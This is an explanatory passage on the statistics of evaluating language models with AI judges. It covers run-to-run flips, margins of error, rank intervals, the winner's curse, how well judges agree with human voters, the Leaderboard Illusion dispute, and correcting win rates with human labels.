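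Frequent flips in a judge's verdicts add little to the margin of error. If a judge picks the candidate with probability p each time, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1−p), which is twice the variance of one verdict. A flip rate of 5.3 per cent therefore adds a variance of about 0.026, compared with a total of about 0.25 for a win rate near 50 per cent. Both candidates contribute to the gap between A and B, so flips would account for about a fifth of its variance at a correlation of 0.5. A judge that never flipped would reduce the margin of error only from 3.4 points to about 3.1.

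Ayyagari also tested whether each pair of neighbouring models on the leaderboard was distinguishable. The test drew a new sample from the existing prompts, used it for both models, picked one of the ten runs for each prompt, and recalculated the scores. It repeated this 20,000 times. If the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95 per cent of the samples, the pair counted as indistinguishable.

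With Gemini as the judge, that was true of six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval 2. To find out why, Ayyagari repeated the Arena-Hard test, first varying only the prompts and then only the judge's runs.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs (%) | Indistinguishable pairs of 9, prompts vary | Runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
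| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the prompts. Haiku's flip rate is about 40 times lower than Sonnet 4.5's, yet its leaderboard has more neighbouring models that can't be told apart. The exact counts depend on how closely matched these ten candidates are.

The 40-fold spread may not be entirely real. If the cloud service sometimes returned a stored reply to a repeated request, a judge would look steadier than it is, and Ayyagari didn't rule this out. A steady judge can also be inaccurate, since one that always chose the longer answer would never change its verdict.

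Rankings from noisier judges can vary more between runs. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge on Arena-Hard, the top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs, although every judge ranked the same model first in every run.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge, which is a sensible way to detect an erratic judge but a poor way to separate two close candidates. Judging five times as many prompts once each would take the same number of judgments and cut the 3.4-point margin of error to 1.5. If new prompts are unavailable, having the candidates write a new answer for each run would at least average out randomness in the answers as well as in the judge.

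### Changing the judge

Changing the judge altered the ranking more than repeating the run did. On AlpacaEval 2 the judges mostly agreed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.96, meaning they ordered one to three of the 45 pairs of candidates differently. On Arena-Hard, tau ranged from 0.42 to 0.87, or three to 13 pairs. Some of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may have arisen because a length limit cut off about 13 per cent of the answers, and the judges may have differed in how they treated unfinished ones.

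Ayyagari's 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating an older one, show the same pattern. With Gemini as the judge, twelve held in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. For three of the other seven, the judges disagreed about the winner. One of those three compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and only Gemini itself ranked Gemini higher.

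Requiring every run of every judge to agree is strict, and adding judges creates more chances to fail. If we count only the winner each judge picks most often, ten of the 15 orderings hold. The orderings are only Ayyagari's expectations, so a failure doesn't mean the judges were wrong.

An ordinary margin of error doesn't include disagreement between judges, which can easily be larger than the margin. The 6.7-point family preference among open models from 2024 is about twice the 3.4-point margin in the example. If A leads B by 5 points with one judge and trails by 2 with another, running more prompts will only measure each judge's preference more precisely. The developer needs other evidence to decide which judge to trust.

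### From pairs to ranks

A leaderboard of ten models has 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5 per cent level would turn up about two "significant" differences. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The smallest of K p-values has to be below 0.05/K, the next below 0.05/(K−1), and so on until one fails. *evalci* applies the correction to every pair of models, so that a user can't test them all and correct only for the few that look interesting.

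*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses corrected tests to give each model a range of plausible ranks. For each model, the method counts the models that are significantly better and those that are significantly worse. With M models in total, the range runs from 1 plus the number better to M minus the number worse.

In an invented example with five models, 805 prompts and verdicts that correlate at 0.5, gaps of 4.4 points or more are significant after the correction, and gaps of 3 points or less are not.

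| Model | Win rate (%) | Models significantly better | Models significantly worse | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Q | 59 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| R | 57 | 0 | 1 | 1–4 |
| S | 54 | 2 | 1 | 3–4 |
| T | 48 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

An ordinary leaderboard would give the five models distinct places, but the data show only that T is last, S is third or fourth, and any of the other three could be first.

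Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to Arena's human votes on 45 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first. OpenAI's o3 was second, but its range ran from 2nd to 7th, and a Mistral model in 28th place had a range from 21st to 32nd. About half of the ranges matched those Arena publishes, and the others were wider.

A more obvious method is to resample the data many times and record the range of ranks each model gets. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, this worked when every model had a different true score. When some were tied, the ranges contained the true ranks only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the counting method. If two models are equally good but one scored higher by chance in the original data, it will also score higher in most of the resamples. This is a serious weakness because models at the top of a leaderboard are often tied or nearly tied.

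### Luck at the top

The leader's score also tends to be too high, even if each candidate's score is a fair estimate before the leader is picked, because the leader is picked for having the highest score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose ten candidates would each win exactly 50 per cent of comparisons in the long run. On 805 prompts their scores will vary by chance, and the highest will be about 1.9 points too high on average if the verdicts correlate at 0.5.

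*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the effect by resampling. For AlpacaEval 2, it draws 412 prompts from the benchmark's 805, allowing repeats, ranks the models again, and records how much higher the new leader scores on the sample than on the full set. The estimated inflation is the average of this difference over 5,000 samples, multiplied by √(412/805) to allow for the smaller sample. Drawing fewer prompts than the benchmark contains increases the noise, so nearly equal models change places instead of keeping their original order.

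The top score among 208 models on AlpacaEval 2 falls from 77.83 to 77.29 after correction. That half-point drop is small, but it would matter on a leaderboard where neighbouring models are often about a point apart. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repairs, the correction is 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases in the record score during 2025 were smaller than that. On a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks, the correction is 3.9 points.

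To check the method, the researchers picked the top-scoring model on half of each benchmark's tasks, then scored it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the model's first score was too high by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced that error to 0.73 points.

They also group models whose ranges of ranks overlap. AlpacaEval 2 has three models in its top group and SWE-bench Verified has 13. But these ranges cover only 80 per cent of the resampled ranks. At the usual 95 per cent, the top group on SWE-bench Verified grows to 24, so the top group on AlpacaEval 2 would probably grow too.

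The correction works on the scores that developers publish, so it can't undo selection that happened earlier. A developer who tests ten versions of a model and announces the best one has picked a score inflated by luck. The inflation is smaller because chance affects versions of one model in similar ways. If their verdicts correlate at 0.9, the top score among ten equally good versions would be about 0.9 points too high instead of 1.9. Scoring the chosen version again on new prompts removes the inflation altogether.

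### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In an early Chatbot Arena dataset with 57,477 votes, removing two was enough for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to overtake another for first place.

In both of those votes, the version in second place had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Upsets strongly affect a Bradley-Terry fit because each vote pulls on a model's estimated strength in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability of a win. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of winning, a loss pulls 19 times as hard as a win.

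Nine of an AI judge's 49,938 verdicts on Chatbot Arena data were enough to change the top-ranked model. The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written two-part questions, was much sturdier. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 human votes or 40 of 2,400 AI verdicts. Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference in fragility between rankings based on human judgments and those based on AI judgments.

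The two-vote result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes to remove. Losing two votes at random would almost never matter. The result mostly shows that the two leaders were practically tied, which a margin of error on the gap would also have shown. The search is more useful for finding unusual votes that someone should read.

A gap can pass this test and still be within the noise. In the 55 against 52 example, someone would have to remove 25 of the 805 prompts, about 3 per cent, to put B ahead of A. That is nearly 900 times the share that changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, but the 3-point gap is still smaller than its margin of error.

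## How well do judges' verdicts match people's?

The margin of error doesn't account for people disagreeing with the judge, so a gap between two models can be far outside the margin even when people prefer the model the judge ranked lower. Developers who check a judge against people can test whether it picks the same winner in single comparisons (item-level agreement), whether it ranks the models in the same order (ranking correlation), and whether it finds gaps of the same size between them. A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a claim that it "agrees with humans" means little unless readers know which one was used.

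### How a judge can often disagree and still rank well

Suppose people compare four models' answers with a reference model's, and two AI judges do the same. The first judge is noisy: it gives the same verdict as people on 40 per cent of comparisons and picks a winner at random for the rest. The second matches people's verdicts, except that it is biased towards model C's style and turns 40 per cent of C's losses into wins.

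| Model | Win rate with people (%) | With the careless judge (%) | With the partial judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 62 | 80 |
| B | 65 | 56 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 30 | 42 | 30 |

The careless judge agrees with people on only 70 per cent of comparisons, because only half of its coin tosses match their verdicts. It still ranks the models perfectly, because the coin tosses move every model's win rate towards 50 per cent by the same proportion. The partial judge agrees with people on 95 per cent of comparisons but puts C above B.

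The careless judge can reliably rank models only if they differ widely. Coin tosses shrink every gap to two-fifths of its size, so A's 15-point lead over B becomes 6 points, which 805 prompts would usually be enough to detect. A 2-point lead would become 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from noise. So a correlation of 0.98 across a whole leaderboard, like the one for AlpacaEval 2 in 2024, is weak evidence about the order of its top two models.

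### Eight judges and 55 models

Kargi and Salinas measured all three kinds of match on the same data. They gave each of eight judges with downloadable weights about 25,000 comparisons between 55 models that Arena's visitors had already voted on. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and the answer with the higher average won. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the result was a tie.

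| Judge | Agreement, ties included (%) | Agreement when both pick a winner (%) | Cohen's kappa | Ranking correlation | Average Elo error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.3 | 74.5 | 0.23 | 0.967 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.5 | 76.2 | 0.23 | 0.976 | 55.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2 | 74.1 | 0.20 | 0.968 | 47.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.4 | 72.8 | 0.19 | 0.956 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.2 | 74.2 | 0.18 | 0.943 | 63.4 |
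| Gemma 4 E4B | 44.8 | 71.9 | 0.17 | 0.926 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.2 | 77.5 | 0.16 | 0.968 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8 | 73.0 | 0.15 | 0.868 | 43.9 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Qwen3.5 27B agreed with voters 47.3 per cent of the time. Its kappa was 0.23, which is poor by the usual standards. That kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 31 per cent agreement, so the judge beat chance by about 16 percentage points out of a possible 69.

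Ties account for much of the disagreement between judges and voters. Voters declared a tie in about 40 per cent of comparisons, while the judges' tie rates ranged from 13 to 47 per cent. Without the ties, Qwen3.5's agreement with voters rises from 47 to 75 per cent, and a developer promoting it as a judge would presumably quote the higher figure.

Agreement on individual comparisons also depends heavily on how close the judges' scores for the two answers are. The judges picked the voter's winner 53 per cent of the time when the scores were almost equal, barely better than chance, and 85 per cent of the time when the scores differed by more than four points. Comparisons between two strong models mostly produce small score differences.

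The ranking correlations look much better, but they leave more room for error than they appear to. They are Spearman correlations, which depend on the squared differences between each model's two ranks. With 55 models, a correlation of 0.976 corresponds to a typical error of three or four places, and Llama's 0.868 to about eight. Most of these judges would reliably place a model in the right quarter of the leaderboard but could easily get its exact rank wrong.

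Some of the remaining errors resemble those of the partial judge. When a judge scored two answers almost equally, it preferred the longer one 55 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. Three of the eight judges overrated models that wrote more, even after Kargi and Salinas allowed for the models' strength.

### Right order, wrong distances

The last column of the table shows the average gap between a model's rating based on the judge's verdicts and its rating based on human votes. This error bears little relation to the other columns. Qwen3 32B had the second-lowest kappa but by far the most accurate ratings. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the models well, but its ratings were off by 63 points on average.

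On average, the eight judges exaggerated the gap between weak and strong models by about 100 points. They rated the weakest quarter of the models 61 points too low and the next quarter 12 too low, while they rated the two stronger quarters 36 and 40 points too high. A model that leads another by 200 points in voters' ratings should win 76 per cent of votes against it, but a judge that stretches the lead to 300 points would give it a win rate of 85 per cent. Win rates from judges therefore approach 100 per cent sooner than those from human votes, and part of a score near 100 per cent is likely to come from this exaggeration.

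This is the opposite of the careless judge's effect, since coin tosses bring the models closer together. The likely explanation is that voters are less consistent than the judges, which narrows the gaps between the ratings built from their votes.

Ties may add to the effect. Suppose a model wins 75 per cent of the comparisons that have a winner. If 40 per cent of all comparisons are ties that count as half a win, its overall win rate is 65 per cent, a lead of about 108 Elo points. If only 13 per cent are ties, its win rate is 72 per cent, a lead of about 162 points. A judge could therefore agree with voters on the winner of every decided comparison and still make the gap between the models 50 per cent larger by declaring fewer ties.

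Kargi and Salinas offer a different explanation. The usual method records a win by 9 points to 8 in the same way as a win by 8 points to 2, so the Bradley-Terry fit can't distinguish close contests from easy ones. Their remedy is to replace each win or loss with a probability,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs)),

where s is A's score minus B's. They choose β to make people's votes as probable as possible, leaving out ties and every vote on the model under test. With β at 0.5, a one-point lead counts as 0.62 of a win and a four-point lead as 0.88.

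Fitting β separately for each judge corrects for differences in how widely judges spread their scores. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores differed by 2.08 points on average and GPT-OSS 120B's by 1.34. DeepSeek's β is correspondingly lower, at 0.36 compared with 0.58 for GPT-OSS, so an average lead counts as about 0.68 of a win with either judge.

The correction cut the average error across the eight judges from 45.9 Elo points to 17.9, and DeepSeek's error from 63.4 to 17.1. It hardly changed the order of the models. It went slightly too far, leaving the strongest quarter of the models 24 points too low on average.

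One of the paper's tests casts doubt on its explanation. When Kargi and Salinas ignored the size of each lead and counted every win as 0.75 and every loss as 0.25, the average error was 17.5 points, about as good as with the fitted probabilities (17.8 in that test). They picked 0.75 after seeing which constant worked best, which nobody could do for a new model. Still, if the lost margins were the main problem, a method that also discards them shouldn't do so well. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the judge's verdicts less certain, whatever the margin.

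Their experiment with panels supports this reading. Taking the most common verdict among all eight judges ranked better than the average single judge (a correlation of 0.958 against 0.936) but estimated distances less accurately, with an error of 56 points against 48. A panel's majority verdict is more consistent than its members' individual verdicts, so it exaggerates the distances more. Averaging the judges' fitted probabilities instead kept the better ranking and cut the error to 16 points, but it still requires running eight judges instead of one.

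### A range for a new model's rating

An average error of 18 points doesn't tell a developer how wrong the rating of one particular model might be. Kargi and Salinas therefore attach a range to each rating, using a technique called split conformal prediction. They take 27 models that have both a human rating and a judge-based one, and divide each model's error by the standard error of its judge-based rating. Then they put the 27 ratios in order and take the 26th smallest, q. For a new model, which needs no human votes, the range is

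judge-based rating ± q × standard error.

If the new model is like the 27 old ones, the range will contain its human rating at least 90 per cent of the time. In tests on 28 other models, the range contained the human rating 92 to 96 per cent of the time. Depending on the judge, the typical range was 74 to 143 Elo points wide, compared with 132 to 261 before the correction. Even 74 points is much wider than the gap between most neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

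The ranges are less reliable when the new model is unlike the old ones. When Kargi and Salinas used the same q on later Arena votes with newer models, the ranges contained the human rating only 71 per cent of the time. On votes from a French-language site, the figure was 82 per cent. Recalculating q from the new data raised both figures to about 94 per cent, but that requires human ratings of some models in the new setting.

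The French data also show that a judge can be good in one setting and unreliable in another. Qwen3 32B, the judge that agreed most often with Arena's voters when both picked a winner, reversed its verdict on 47 per cent of the French comparisons when the answers were swapped. The size of its leads hardly predicted whether voters would agree with it. The correction, which turns those leads into probabilities, lowered its ranking correlation from 0.81 to 0.58. A developer can detect the reversals without human votes by running the judge in both orders.

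### Harder material

The belief that AI judges can stand in for people owes a lot to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a 2023 paper by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues. They reported that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The closest equivalent in the 2026 study, also excluding ties, is 72 to 78 per cent. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the newer judges are worse, because the prompts, voters and models all differ, and the models of 2023 were probably easier to tell apart.

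Agreement with people on everyday requests is also weak evidence that a judge is reliable on material it finds difficult. Roytburg and colleagues tested judges on multiple-choice questions with an answer key. When two of the large judges had answered a question incorrectly, they usually preferred their own answer to a correct one. The same situation arises when a judge evaluates a stronger model, which can answer questions that the judge cannot.

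Many of the most important questions have no answer key, so expert judgment is the only standard available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

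Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. After them, preferences that researchers were strongly confident in matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident preferences where the two scores were at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would pick the same proposal 77 per cent of the time.

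The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60 per cent of the pairs. The lowest score was about 41 per cent, and almost every model was within the range expected from guessing.

Even the 60 per cent may be partly luck. A model that guesses on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 19 such models should score close to 60. Two further results suggest that Fable 5 has some real skill. Its score rose the more it reasoned, from 48 per cent at the lowest setting to 60 at the highest, and rose by as much when it scored one proposal at a time. It also scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which means it got about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question.

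On those 18 pairs, the models seem to have dwelt on how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told both models and researchers not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals also moved some models' probabilities by as much as 25 points.

The human figure of 77 per cent comes from a slightly different test. Often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew one researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent.

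The researchers had also discussed the proposals with each other, which the models couldn't do. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. A commenter added that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which is hardly enough to form a considered opinion. The timetable allowed about six minutes for reading and scoring and four for discussion.

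A model that is strong at other tasks may still judge research proposals poorly. Baig and colleagues place Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance when judging proposals. A high win rate from such a judge would be almost meaningless.

### What people disagree about

If experts agree with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they talk, we can't expect a judge to match any one of them much more often. Whether a low match rate counts against the judge depends on why the experts disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the disagreements by cause.

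- In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal.
- In 9 per cent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work.
- In 23 per cent, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise.
- In 21 per cent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

Misreadings are errors, and a judge that agreed with them would be wrong. Disagreements that come from different expectations may take years of research to settle. Those that come from different weights may never be settled, in which case no verdict is correct for everyone.

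People and models should also see the same material. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 12 models can tell if a research idea is methodologically viable. Its labels for 1,099 real proposals come from reviewers. For 327 of the proposals, it also has verdicts from experts who saw only the proposal, which allows a comparison on the same material.

Arena's votes are a weaker standard than any of this. Each comparison in the data that Kargi and Salinas used has a single vote, from a visitor who may have skimmed both answers, so the data can't show how often two visitors would have agreed. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer with an invented detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human labelling, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with free votes. Its 48 per cent agreement is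 about the same as the eight AI judges' rate with ties included, so if Surge AI counted ties in the same way, its reviewers matched Arena's voters no better than the judges did.

Arena's voters are known to favor lists, length and cheerfulness, and a developer can tune a model to suit them. According to Surge AI, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for Arena answered a question about the time with several bulleted options, bold text and emoji, but didn't give the time. A judge that rated such a model lower than Arena's voters did would correlate slightly less with people, even though the lower rating would be justified.

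### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

Arena's ranking can also be distorted even when every vote is sincere. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the site, publish the best score and withdraw the others. One company tested 27. The paper also found that Arena showed some companies' models to visitors more often, which gives those companies more data about what voters like. The study covered 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, according to a summary by Cohere, an AI company whose researchers worked on it.

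The study also involved an interested party. Some of its researchers had submitted Cohere's models to Arena. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they wrote that the project began when one of those models seemed to appear less often than its commercial rivals.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any company may submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since the start of 2025. It shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer good answers. LMArena also said that the claimed boost of 100 points or more came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards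 zero as new votes came in.

The 11 points are a credible estimate of the effect of luck. If 50 versions were equally good and 40 per cent of the votes were ties, an ordinary bell-curve calculation shows that the luckiest version would score about 11 points too high. With 27 versions, it would score about 10 points too high. That is enough for a model to overtake one with a similar score, but not enough to make a mediocre model a leader.

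However, luck is only part of the advantage. If the versions really differ, the company learns which one voters like best and releases it, and new votes won't remove that gain. LMArena sees this as a service, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model, and it is one if votes track quality. But if the best-scoring version won by adding bullet points, the company has learned how to please Arena's visitors, and a rival that tested only one version hasn't had the same chance.

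LMArena promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions and to mark retired models more clearly. If a provider had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would label the released model's score provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes.

The critics had submitted the same model to LMArena twice and received ratings of 1069 and 1054. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was well within the margins of error, which were around 20 points or more. Since two human ratings of the same model can differ by 15 points, an 18-point average error for an AI judge is less serious than it sounds.

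The other concerns a claim that training on Arena's data could improve performance by 112 per cent. LMArena objected that the experiment measured this on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, and so wasn't representative of Arena. That objection defends Arena's votes but casts some doubt on Arena-Hard. If training on Arena data can raise a model's Arena-Hard score a great deal without a matching gain in votes, the benchmark's correlation with Arena won't last once developers start training this way.

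### When a judge may be more accurate than a voter

Agreement between a judge and a voter has a ceiling set by the voter's own mistakes. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, voters pick it with probability a, the judge picks it with probability b, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

If voters are right 80 per cent of the time, two voters would agree on 68 per cent of pairs, and a perfect judge would agree with a voter on only 80 per cent. A judge that agrees with voters 75 per cent of the time would be right on about 92 per cent of pairs, so it would be more accurate than the voters.

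The assumption that the judge's and voters' mistakes are unrelated is weak. If both favour answers with a confident tone, they will often pick the same wrong answers, and the judge could reach 75 per cent agreement while being no more accurate than the voters. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show which is more reliable. To find out, a developer needs to have both the judge and the voters mark pairs in which one answer is known to be correct.

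A capable judge has the best chance of beating a casual voter when checking an answer takes work that the voter won't do. Few voters will trace a 200-line program or redo a long integral, and a judge that can solve the problem itself, as Arena-Hard asks it to, may spot an error the voter never looked for. The advantage shrinks if the problem is too hard for the judge as well, and it may vanish in fields like safety research, where even the best model in the *TASTE* study did only a little better than guessing. A judge can't be more accurate than the voter on matters of personal taste. Someone who asked for a birthday poem and liked the sillier one can't be mistaken about that, although the next voter might have chosen the other.

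## Can a small set of human labels correct a win rate?

Developers can have people label some of the comparisons by marking which answer is better. Comparing these labels with the judge's choices shows how the judge errs, and developers can use this to correct its win rate in two main ways. To keep the arithmetic simple, this section assumes that neither people nor the judge declare ties.

Let p be the share of prompts on which people prefer the candidate, which is the figure the developer wants. The judge has two accuracy rates:

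- q1 is how often it picks the candidate when people prefer the candidate.
- q0 is how often it picks the reference model when people prefer the reference model.

The judge gives the candidate a win either correctly, on a share q1 × p of the prompts, or by mistake, on a share (1 − q0) × (1 − p). The win rate it reports is therefore

observed rate = q1 × p + (1 − q0) × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

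p = (observed rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Suppose both accuracy rates are 0.9 and the judge's win rate for the candidate is 70 per cent. The corrected win rate is (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 75 per cent. To check this, suppose people prefer the candidate on 75 of 100 prompts. On average, the judge would pick the candidate on 90 per cent of those 75 (67.5) and 10 per cent of the other 25 (2.5), for a total of 70.

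The correction turns an observed win rate of 95 per cent into 0.85 / 0.80, or 106 per cent, which is impossible. A judge that misses a tenth of the candidate's wins should report a win rate of at most 90 per cent, even if people prefer the candidate every time. Luck in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the excess, because on 805 prompts 95 per cent is almost five standard errors above 90.

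However, the accuracy rates may be wrong. If q1 comes from only 50 human labels, its standard error is about 4 points, so the true rate could easily be 0.95, which would make the corrected win rate 100 per cent. If q1 comes from 1,000 labels, it is more likely that the judge treats this candidate differently from the models used to measure q1. A judge biased towards a candidate's formatting will pick that candidate more often whether or not people do, which raises q1 and lowers q0. An observed rate of 95 per cent can then correspond to very different human win rates.

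| q1 | q0 | Corrected win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.97 | 0.7 | 97 |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 94 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 79 |

q0 is hard to measure near the ceiling. If people prefer the candidate 95 per cent of the time, 100 labels will include only about five cases where they prefer the reference model.

The correction can't lower a perfect score. With an observed rate of 100 per cent, the formula becomes q0 / (q0 + q1 − 1), which is never less than 1, however biased the judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the same problem at the other end of the scale. A judge that checked an AI agent's transactions reported no defects, although people had confirmed 23 defects, so the formula gave a defect rate of zero or below.

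Lee and colleagues' software lowers any result above 100 per cent to 100, so a sign that the accuracy rates may be wrong looks like a perfect score.

### Do the accuracy rates carry over to a new candidate?

The main attraction of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that developers could reuse their labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that one set can serve for many candidates, provided the judge's accuracy rates are the same for all of them. A judge's preference for models from its own family would be enough to break that condition.

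*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often GPT-4o-mini agreed with human votes on Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. When people preferred the other model, GPT-4o-mini agreed 74 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 votes, so some of the variation is chance.

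Rates this low can reverse a result. People preferred Claude to Qwen3-235B in 45.1 per cent of votes, but by the formula above, a judge with GPT-4o-mini's measured rates for that pair would give Claude a win rate of about 62 per cent.

Researchers sometimes lack suitable labels and have to assume that a judge's accuracy rates carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments made similar points. None of the 164 labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, but the study applied the accuracy rates measured on the labelled pairs to such pairs as well. It calls this assumption "plausible but untested".

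A developer can instead measure separate rates for different groups, such as short and long answers, and correct each group before combining them. Lee and colleagues suggest this, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes such differences in its estimates. But every extra group needs its own labels, and someone has to guess which features affect the judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

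Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, doesn't need the two accuracy rates. It estimates the judge's average error on the candidate and subtracts it from the judge's win rate. Here is an invented example with AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts.

1. The judge compares the answers to all 805 prompts and gives the candidate a win rate of 70 per cent.
2. People label a random 100 of those comparisons and prefer the candidate on 64.
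3. On the same 100, the judge preferred the candidate on 72, so the average human-minus-judge difference is −8 points.
4. Adding that difference to 70 gives a corrected win rate of 62 per cent.

The judge's win rate for the candidate was 72 per cent on the 100 labelled prompts but 70 per cent overall, so the labelled prompts probably favoured the candidate slightly. The method therefore subtracts 2 points from the human figure of 64 per cent, giving 62 per cent.

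An unreliable judge is a poor guide to whether the sample was favourable. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the 2-point adjustment by a weight estimated from the data. This weight is close to zero for a useless judge.

Suppose people and the judge disagree on 20 of the 100 labelled comparisons. Only the judge prefers the candidate in 14 of them, and only people do in the other 6. The judge's accuracy rates are then 0.91 and 0.61, so all the methods can use the same data.

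| Method | Estimated win rate (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70 | 3.2 |
| Human labels alone | 64 | 9.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 60 | about 16 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 62 | 8.7 |
| PPI++ | 63 | 8.0 |

The judge's small margin of error is misleading because it doesn't include the judge's bias. Prediction-powered inference does only slightly better than the 100 labels alone, and the Rogan-Gladen correction does much worse. Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to estimate how accurate the judge is, and doesn't use the fact that people preferred the candidate 64 times in 100. It also divides by q0 + q1 − 1, here 0.52, which nearly doubles any error in the numerator. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

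The labelled comparisons have to be a random subset of the ones being scored. If people label only the creative-writing prompts and the judge makes most of its mistakes on code, the −8 points will be the wrong correction for the full set. Labelling only the comparisons that were difficult for the judge causes a similar problem.

Labels collected on another candidate's answers can also mislead, even if the judge has the same error rates for both candidates. Lee and colleagues simulate a judge that agrees with people 90 per cent of the time when they prefer the candidate (q1 = 0.9) and 70 per cent of the time when they don't (q0 = 0.7). If people prefer a candidate 75 per cent of the time, the judge also reports 75 per cent, because its two kinds of mistake cancel out, so the average difference between judge and human labels is zero. If people prefer another candidate 50 per cent of the time,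 the judge reports 60 per cent, and applying the first candidate's correction of zero leaves that score 10 points too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction would return the correct 50 per cent.

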